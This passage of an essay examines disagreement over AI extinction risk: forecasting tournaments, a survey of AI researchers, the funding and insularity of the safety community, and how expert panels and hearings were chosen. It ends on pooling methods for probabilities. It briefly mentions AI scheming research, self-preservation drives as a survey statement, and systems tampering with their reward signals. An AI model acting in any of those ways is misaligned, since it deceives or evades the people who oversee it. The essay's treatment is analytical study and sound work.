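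The experts forecast AI better than the superforecasters did, though they were still too cautious, but they did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the 0.32 million the superforecasters had predicted and the experts' 0.60 million.

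In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about technologies they follow closely, and in AI that optimism happened to be correct. If so, the AI results are weaker evidence of special insight than they appear. Four questions about one technology over three years are too little evidence to rule this out.

The Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so participants with better short-run accuracy were not clearly more or less worried than the others. With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, the comparison could easily have missed a weak relationship.

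### The 2026 panel and the grading of AI 2027

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts on AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the responses from April and May of that year. The survey required AGI to outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

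In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive 14 years later than the experts did. The two projects used different definitions, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect it later than experts do.

The panel may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In another 2026 report, on the future of AI research, the Institute judges from recent test results that its median expert expects considerably less progress than is occurring. Both groups in the tournament also underestimated progress. This is some reason to make the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because a system can do very well on tests and still do a month of accounting work worse than a competent accountant.

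*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule. At that rate, something the scenario expects to take a year would take about 18 months.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they reported that they had expected faster progress than occurred. Their error also looks small compared with that of the tournament's superforecasters, though the forecasters made their predictions in 2025, months ahead, when the trend was much easier to see. None of the predictions they graded was about extinction.

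### From capabilities to extinction

A forecaster who was right about the Olympiad deserves more attention when they predict what AI will be able to do next. But for a powerful AI system to cause extinction, it would also have to pursue something incompatible with human survival, people would have to fail to stop it, and it would have to succeed in killing everyone, or nearly everyone.

Suppose Ann and Ben both think powerful AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2100. Ann thinks it would then have a 50% chance of causing extinction, and Ben thinks 5%, so their overall estimates are 20% and 2%. If rapid progress persuades both of them that powerful AI is 90% likely, their overall estimates rise to 45% and 4.5%. Both underestimated progress equally, but Ann's estimate is still ten times Ben's, and nothing they have learned shows which of them is right about how likely powerful AI is to cause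 extinction.

In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters also reconsidered the risk on the assumption that AGI would exist by 2070, and their median for extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still only a third of the experts' 3%, which didn't depend on that assumption. In May 2023, after GPT-4 had come out, the Institute asked a few participants again, and most kept their original estimates.

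The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are still a small reason to doubt their low estimates of AI risk. People who dismissed recent progress as hype had less reason to think carefully about what a very capable system might do, and faster progress leaves less time to make such systems safe. A commenter on the Institute's announcement also noted that some forecasters with outstanding recent records, including a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters might belong to the same community.

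After considering whether the tournament should change his mind, Scott Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33% to 20–25%, which is still at least six times the experts' median. He found it hard to dismiss a large group of experts and skilled forecasters, but McCluskey's account of their arguments made him less inclined to defer to them. He described his new estimate as the lowest he could make himself believe.

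### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI, they argue, has no similar past cases and no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement.

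Narayanan and Kapoor accept that personal judgement can be useful when a forecaster has a record that others can check. But they don't think a good record on ordinary events carries over to very rare ones, because forecasters can exaggerate small risks for years without hurting their scores much. For example, one common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, the experts' 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.00001. A forecaster could make up that difference by doing very slightly better on one election question.

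They also argue on political grounds that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as the belief that there is a 10% chance of extinction. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

Karger responds to this kind of criticism by saying that decision-makers rely on forecasts anyway. People who call a congressional hearing on extinction assume that the risk is big enough to deserve one, even if nobody there says how big. He would prefer people to state their estimates so that others can challenge them, and he compares this to central banks tracking forecasters' inflation expectations. He acknowledges that the experts and the superforecasters "might both be wrong".

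As he says, decisions usually imply something about the probability, but often they imply very little. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. If the rule costs $10 billion, it is worth having as long as the risk is above 0.1%. Both groups in the tournament put the risk well above that, so a legislator who trusts either group can support the rule without choosing between them. If the rule costs $500 billion, the risk has to be above 5%, so the rule would be justified on the experts' estimate of 12% but not on the superforecasters' 2.13%.

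For cheap measures, Narayanan and Kapoor's advice and Karger's support much the same policies. One of the sceptics in the follow-up project thought that even a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. That is reasonable for rules on testing and reporting, but not for a long halt to AI development, which could cost trillions of dollars and delay new medicines. A government considering a halt has to judge how large the risk is, and so far the tournament's scores give it no reason to prefer the experts' figure to the superforecasters'.

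Karger partly agrees with people who doubt that such figures are useful. US intelligence agencies experimented with crowd forecasts after Tetlock's tournaments. The forecasts were accurate, but the agencies mostly left them out of their reports, partly because officials wanted to know the reasoning behind a number before acting on it. Officials have even more reason to ask for the reasoning behind extinction forecasts, because nobody can point to a record of accuracy on them.

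## Why researchers with similar training disagree

The superforecasters and the experts in the tournament came from different backgrounds, so their disagreement isn't very surprising. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is harder to explain. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and both men spent decades on neural networks, yet their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

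Researchers who aren't worried about existential risk from AI may never have come across the arguments for it. To look into this, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI researchers how well they knew the ideas behind the worry and whether they shared it.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS. The rest included doctoral students, some of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that Field also held and that paid for the survey.

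Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for six of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
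| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Respondents who thought the risks were overstated were also more likely to think that AIs will remain tools and that we can always turn them off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Other respondents expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls this the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. He says this group tends to compare future systems to a species, whereas the first group compares them to other software.

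Two people can agree completely about how a neural network learns and still compare future AI to different things. One may think of software, which did nothing until a person ran it, while another may think of species and what happened to the mammoths, as the worried forecasters did in the 2023 project. Knowing how to train today's models doesn't settle which comparison is better for a system that nobody has built.

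The groups holding Field's two views overlap, though. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought public discussion exaggerated the risks but still wanted someone to work on them.

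The safety researchers were also much more inclined to believe that existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at science and engineering than the best human scientists. A professor who doubts this could accept every argument about how an AGI would behave and still not be alarmed by the next language model. So part of the disagreement is about what the technology can become, and reading about alignment won't necessarily change anyone's mind about that.

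### Unfamiliar terms

Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, which Pinker's critics accuse him of leaving out, and scalable oversight, which Marks works on at Anthropic. People who knew the terms less well tended to be less worried. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

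Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but his evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so even if the link is entirely causal, familiarity with the term explains only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

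The safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the ERA fellowship. There were probably only seven of them, because all nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, rounded). The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14. Field's academics are a more useful sample, but only about one in ten of the people he emailed responded, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

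The abstract also wrongly says that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In Field's table, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the other 37% knew at least a little about it. The 21% are those who said they knew it well or fairly well.

People can consider an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% barely knew that term, at least 14% must have accepted something like the idea without being familiar with its name.

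A sceptic could also reverse Field's reasoning and argue that if unfamiliarity with safety research explains why people are calm, unfamiliarity with machine learning might explain why others are alarmed. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, especially difficult topics such as Markov random fields, which model how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. The survey provides similarly weak evidence for both explanations.

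### Who chooses to read about AI risk

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers are worried about existential risk. Half of them read the safety literature because it is about what worries them. 5% of the other 900 also read it, and nobody who reads it changes their mind.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the safety literature | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Didn't read it | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |

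In a survey of these 1,000 people, readers would be almost ten times as likely to be worried as non-readers, even though reading has persuaded no one.

Suppose instead that only 55 of the 1,000 are worried at first. Ninety-five people happen to read the literature, five of whom are already worried, and it convinces half of the other 90. The survey would produce the same table. Field asked people about their reading and their beliefs at the same time, so his correlations can't show whether the literature persuades people or attracts those who are already worried.

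Selection is a plausible explanation for why researchers who know the AI safety literature well tend to be more worried about existential risk. People who join AI safety fellowships usually take the risk seriously already, and a researcher who finds the first argument silly is unlikely to keep reading. The pattern therefore doesn't show that skeptics would change their minds if they read more, just as astrologers' greater knowledge of astrology doesn't show that astronomers would believe in horoscopes if they studied them.

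A researcher who has never considered an argument can't have rejected it for a good reason. It is therefore fair to criticize people who confidently dismiss the risk without knowing the arguments for it, but we don't know whether those arguments would change their minds.

### The reading experiment

Field tested persuasion more directly. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, so worried people couldn't pick the alarming ones, and then asked respondents to rate the same statements again.

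Three of the texts were warnings. One was by Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor and textbook author. Another came from a well-known essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about the dangers of other technologies. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic near future. For comparison, some people read a Wired article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

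Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect from any of the texts. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing.

He takes this resistance as a sign that the two views are robust and that people may be defensive about them. That is possible, but the texts took less than five minutes to read and had only about 22 readers each. An experiment that small could easily miss a modest effect. The result is a reason to doubt that a short article will convert many researchers, but it is weak evidence about what a year of study would do.

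One respondent complained that the text extended a trend from a few points on a graph, and said that the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually give transistors too small to be physically possible. Another compared such reasoning to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's. These readers understood the argument well enough to object to it, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain their scepticism.

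The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project are better evidence, because they learned the worried side's arguments well and hardly changed their estimates. But the organisers had chosen them for their low estimates, and a doctoral student who has never thought about the subject might be easier to persuade. A university could test this by randomly assigning students to a term's seminar on AI safety or on something else, then asking both groups for their views a year later.

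### Forums, fellowships and funders

Researchers also choose whom to work with, and those people affect what they read next. Shazeda Ahmed, who was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied this with colleagues in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club to discuss the ethics of technology. The club reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about the future of AI. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum posts about how to make such models safe.

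Ahmed and colleagues call the people around this student an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They say four activities hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is near gives a student a reason to change careers, and the student's later research may inform the next forecast.

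In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed says she began the study in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field. She wondered whether the whole community might have dissolved by 2023. His company went bankrupt and its grant-making fund closed, but the community kept growing.

Much of the money now comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to recipients working on advanced AI, including nonprofits, universities and individual researchers. It also helped pay for AI Impacts' surveys and the 2023 project with the sceptics. So one donor has funded much of the research on reducing the risk and some of the best evidence on what people believe about it.

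Donors close to effective altruism also pay for much of the training. One programme, MATS, pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS have increased about twentyfold in three years and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Writers can join the Alignment Forum, where many of these researchers publish, only after earning "significant trust" from existing members, even if they do alignment research for a living.

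Fellowships can increase the number of worried researchers even if nobody discovers anything new about the risk. Worried donors fund them, people who are already worried apply, and mentors who share the worry choose among the applicants. A few years later there are many more AI safety experts, nearly all of them concerned, but their agreement does poorly on Goldman's test of independence.

Funding is an imperfect guide to belief, because researchers can accept a grant without sharing the funder's ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors treated Bankman-Fried's money like any other grant and used it to get out of teaching for a term. She worries that they didn't look into the ideas behind it.

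### What AI safety researchers reply

Researchers inside this network say they had little choice. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Government agencies paid for little of the research, so it depended on donors who cared about the problem. It is also unsurprising that people in such a small field know one another.

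Their other main reply is that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated. So many overworked referees have had ChatGPT write their reviews that ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has condemned the practice.

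It makes sense to publish a test of a new model online straight away, because speed matters there. Speed doesn't justify never sending the more general arguments to referees, since some of them are more than twenty years old. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, they gave him other reasons. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. The first reason is close to what critics, including several of the people McLean interviewed, mean when they complain of insularity.

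This insularity has done the field some harm. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods. A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to cooperate while pursuing other goals, with experiments from fifty years ago in which scientists convinced themselves that apes had learned language. Its authors take the risk seriously, but they worry that a "tight-knit community" expecting rogue AI will see it too readily in ambiguous results.

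To its credit, the network tolerates some criticism of itself. Transformer published an article criticising the influence of Coefficient Giving, its main funder, and disclosed the funding there.

### Who writes papers with whom

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly co-author papers with people in their own field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and labelled each one by its vocabulary. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group.

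This figure makes the two fields look more separate than they are. Roytburg and Miller label an author "pure safety" if all of the author's papers use only safety terms, and "pure ethics" if they use only ethics terms. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can't have written a paper together, because the joint paper would change at least one of their labels. Everyone who works with both sides goes into a "mixed" group, which contains 51% of the authors with two or more papers.

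The definitions also affect their other main result. Among pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random. But shuffling allows safety and ethics authors to be direct collaborators, which the real labels rule out, so some of the gap comes from the definitions.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connections are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure is still 53% when the field labels are shuffled among authors. Most co-author networks depend heavily on a few very prolific people, so the 58% figure is weak evidence that safety and ethics researchers avoid one another.

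By a simpler and more convincing count, only 609 of the 6,442 papers (9.5%) used terms from both lists. About half of the regular authors have worked on both subjects or on something in between, but they seldom discuss both in one paper. The study leaves out preprints and forum posts.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about, using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they collected its papers from an earlier review, 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

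On some topics, almost all the work came from one side. Ethics researchers wrote about people who can't appeal against an automated decision, while safety researchers wrote about systems that tamper with their own reward signals. Both sides studied unreliable tests, weak regulation and the difficulty of explaining what a model does, but they often meant different things by "explaining". In ethics, an explanation is usually for someone affected by a decision, such as a person refused a loan, while in safety it is more often for an engineer who wants to monitor or control the model.

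Papers on AI safety and AI ethics have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of this may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write their abstracts. If the convergence is real, it is in which problems researchers study. Two researchers can work on the same test for deception and still give very different probabilities of extinction.

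### AI ethics, universities and company money

Critics of AI safety have networks of their own. Ahmed's study of an insular community appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday, alongside Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the issue, told Hendrix that she had asked around for unpublished papers about power, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said they had wanted a "supportive peer review process".

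According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers complained that some of the papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. He thinks those reviewers were enforcing computer science's reluctance to criticise itself. He may be right, just as Yudkowsky's readers may be right that universities unfairly ignored AI risk. But in both cases, people faced objections from outsiders and then found friendlier readers, so anyone who distrusts LessWrong for that reason should be a little wary of the special issue too.

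AI ethics research also depends on donors who share its aims. Gebru's institute started with money from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, which all fund work on inequality and social justice. Neither that money nor Coefficient Giving's support for METR makes the resulting research or measurements wrong.

Universities also select people. When most academics considered alignment fringe, a student who wanted to work on it had good reason to go to a nonprofit or a company instead. Professors may therefore be calmer about the risk partly because some of the people who worried about it left. Academics now have more reason to work on it. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that safety has become a "super, super hot topic". In a 2024 paper, she and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that academics were taking up one popular branch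 of it because "there is free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need people to give grants to.

Many professors also take money from technology companies. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology firms. They compared this to the tobacco industry's funding of medical research. Tobacco companies wanted to hear that smoking was safe, but AI companies might want professors to say that their products are harmless or that they are extraordinarily powerful. This makes it hard to know in which direction to correct for any bias from the funding.

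Burrell and Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. Google's objections to the "Stochastic Parrots" paper partly support this claim, but the paper still came out, and AI Impacts found the same median estimate of the risk among academics and industry researchers. A direct test would compare professors who take company money with colleagues in the same departments who don't, but nobody seems to have done this for views on existential risk.

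### Boundary work

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the way scientists describe the limits of science to win authority and resources for themselves. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and popular lecturer. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he stressed that science was practical and based on observation. When he compared it with engineering, he stressed that it was theoretical and that scientists pursued it for its own sake. Both descriptions were partly true, and each made science look better than the rival he was discussing.

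People on both sides of the AI dispute do something similar. In a passage that Field quotes, Yampolskiy says that AI researchers usually specialise in one branch of the subject, and that this "does not immediately make them experts" in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily a cybersecurity expert. That is a fair point, but it also makes LeCun an outsider. Field's reference list calls Yampolskiy's paper *AI Risk Denialism*, a title that suggests a comparison with people who reject climate science. The comparison is unfair, because climate deniers reject many measurements, whereas nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI.

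Metcalf, a critic, told Hendrix that donors were pouring resources into an "anti-human ideology that's ungrounded in science", and that its vision of the future was so wrong that it wasn't worth pointing out. If he can place the forecasts outside science, he doesn't have to find the mistake in any of them.

It can still be right to exclude people from a field, as chemists did when they stopped treating alchemists as colleagues. A claim that someone is outside the field is more useful if it includes an error the person made because they didn't know the field. Yampolskiy's side can point to Pinker, who left instrumental convergence out of his argument. Metcalf could have named a forecast that fails for lack of evidence, but in the interview he mostly objected to the forecasters' values.

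Researchers also disagree about what "AI safety" means. On the simplest definition, any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that this doesn't fit how the field's researchers and organisations talk about their work. Under the simplest definition, Buolamwini and Gebru were doing AI safety research when they tested face classifiers on dark-skinned women, and Gebru would be one of the best-known safety researchers in the world.

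Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) describe how effective altruists have redrawn boundaries in other fields too, in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. Health specialists had used the label "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that received less attention than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Max Dalton, who had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on these diseases, counted HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as neglected too when he estimated where donations would do most good. One of the researchers' interviewees asked how far a clever outsider can get by reading, "and how much do you need actual expertise?"

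In global health, outsiders can sometimes check experts' claims. The charity Giving What We Can recommended deworming treatments partly because of a 2009 cost estimate, which it revised in 2012 after other people found serious errors in the underlying figures. Researchers can also give the pills to some children and not others, then compare their health. Yampolskiy and Metcalf have no comparable trial to settle who counts as an expert on existential risk from AI.

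## How to choose and weight experts who disagree

Nobody can run an experiment to find out who is an expert on existential risk from AI, but governments still have to decide whom to ask about it. In 2026, organizers chose AI experts in very different ways for an international report, a United Nations panel and a hearing in New York.

### The International AI Safety Report

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of research on advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedures for the first edition. Under those rules, Bengio appoints the writers and makes the final decisions about the text. He is supposed to choose people from a range of backgrounds, but they don't need a doctorate, a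 university post or a minimum number of citations.

Governments have less influence. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages list Canada's chief science adviser and a professor from São Paulo among the panel's members.

Of the 33 writers besides Bengio, 14 list a university, four a research institute such as France's Inria, and one a British government research agency. The other 14, including Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, work at nonprofits and similar research groups or describe themselves as independent. None of the 33 lists a company that develops AI models, though Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among 18 firms that reviewed a draft.

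The writers didn't have to agree about P(doom), and they include Sayash Kapoor, who thinks such probabilities are too unreliable for policy. The senior advisers include both Hinton and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take AI Impacts' survey. But neither Yudkowsky's institute nor Gebru's is listed among the organisations that reviewed the draft.

When members of the advisory panel disagree, Bengio and the officials who support him look for a compromise. If they can't find one, he decides, and members who still object can have their objections noted in a footnote or an appendix. The summary page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which officials updated in July 2025, still mentions this option. The procedures offer it only to the advisory panel. The writers have a disclaimer that the text doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views, so a reader can't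 tell which sentences Kapoor would have written differently. This is a real weakness when Bengio, who has the final say, puts the risk at 20%.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's FAQ on the panel. In its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary outlook, and a balance of regions and of men and women. It allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 of them, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

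The UN General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports. The United States voted against, arguing that the panel goes beyond the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution doesn't oblige the UN to publish the disclosures.

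Going by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 26 of the 40 members work mainly at universities and seven at companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Five work elsewhere, and two biographies give no current employer. Several members have more than one job. Bengio, whom the members elected co-chair alongside the journalist Maria Ressa, is both a professor and co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. Hardly anyone on the panel is an independent researcher like Yudkowsky or Gebru.

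The panel members' biographies mention children's rights and space radiation, but not pathogens or nuclear weapons. That is reasonable for a panel whose subjects include schools, jobs and health care, but it means the panel has little specialist knowledge of how AI might kill everyone.

The resolution contains no procedure for handling disagreements. After the vote, the British representative urged the new members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their rules. Five months later the members issued the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They describe it as a broad consensus and say that no member has to endorse every point.

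In the executive summary, the panel warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods of managing the risks, and that this "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Like the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the warning gives no probability. The panel's 40 members had only three months to write the report, and a group that large can agree most quickly on vague wording.

### The New York hearing

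On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on AI. Jacob Coxon testified at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, who wants to pass a package of bills to regulate the industry, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, appeared by video.

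Four companies sent representatives, three of them after Menin's office had warned that it might subpoena them. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, did not attend despite a subpoena. Three of the four company witnesses work on policy, and the fourth is Logan Graham of Anthropic, whose team tests new models for dangerous abilities. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* also lists two city officials. These nine were a small part of the programme, since Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that the council had scheduled 14 panels with dozens of speakers. Press reports name no academics, though some of the other speakers may have been academics.

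| People chosen | University | Company | Elsewhere or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report: 33 writers besides Bengio | 14 | 0 | 19, including 14 at nonprofits and similar groups or working alone |
| UN panel: 40 members | 26 | 7 | 7 |
| New York hearing: 9 witnesses named in the press | 0 | 4 | 5: three former company researchers and two city officials |

The best-known witnesses were qualified by their experience inside an AI company. That experience makes them useful on whether the companies follow their own safety rules, which the council could regulate. It is a much weaker qualification for Coxon's statement that humanity is "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path.

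A hearing doesn't need a consensus, so the witnesses could contradict one another in public. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". The transcript shows exactly who disagreed with whom, which the two expert reports don't. But Menin helped choose the witnesses and wants the bills to pass, so we can't infer the balance of opinion among researchers from her hearing.

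A US Senate subcommittee had held its own hearing on AI agents five days earlier. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman declined an invitation and that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed whether existing laws make companies liable for what their agents do. Ohm was a well-chosen witness because this is a legal question, which he could address without estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.

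Members of a scientific panel could sign dissenting opinions, as judges on many courts do. Their reports would then show disagreement openly, as a hearing does, and could still be carefully reviewed.

### Averages of probabilities and odds

Suppose a panel does ask its members for the probability of the same event by the same date. It then has a list of numbers that may differ a thousandfold, and a minister who wants one figure. The simplest way to get one is a weighted average:

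p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A panel can combine its experts' probabilities by taking a weighted average, using weights that add up to 1. This is exactly right if one of the experts has the correct probability and each expert's weight is the chance that they are the one who has it.

The other common method uses odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The panel raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and turns the combined odds O back into a probability:

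O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

p = O/(1 + O)

Averaging experts' probabilities and taking the geometric mean of their odds can give very different answers when the experts are far apart. If Yudkowsky's estimate is 95% and LeCun's is 0.01%, their average is 47.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to a probability of 4.2%.

Differences between very low estimates barely affect an average. LeCun could raise his estimate from 0.01% to 1%, and the average would rise by only half a percentage point. If we take the geometric mean of the odds instead, a change from 0.01% to 0.1% matters about as much as a change from 1% to 10%. That seems fairer to someone who has good reasons for saying 0.01%, but it is also risky because one careless expert who gives a tiny number can greatly lower the panel's combined estimate.

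### Cooke's classical model

Both formulas need weights, and setting them by reputation still leaves a panel with the problem of deciding which experts to trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) how to base the weights on test performance. In his "classical model", experts first answer questions about quantities in their field that the organisers know and the experts don't.

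For each quantity, an expert gives three values. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke then looks at the shares that really fell in each range, s₁ to s₄, and measures how far they are from those targets:

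D = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

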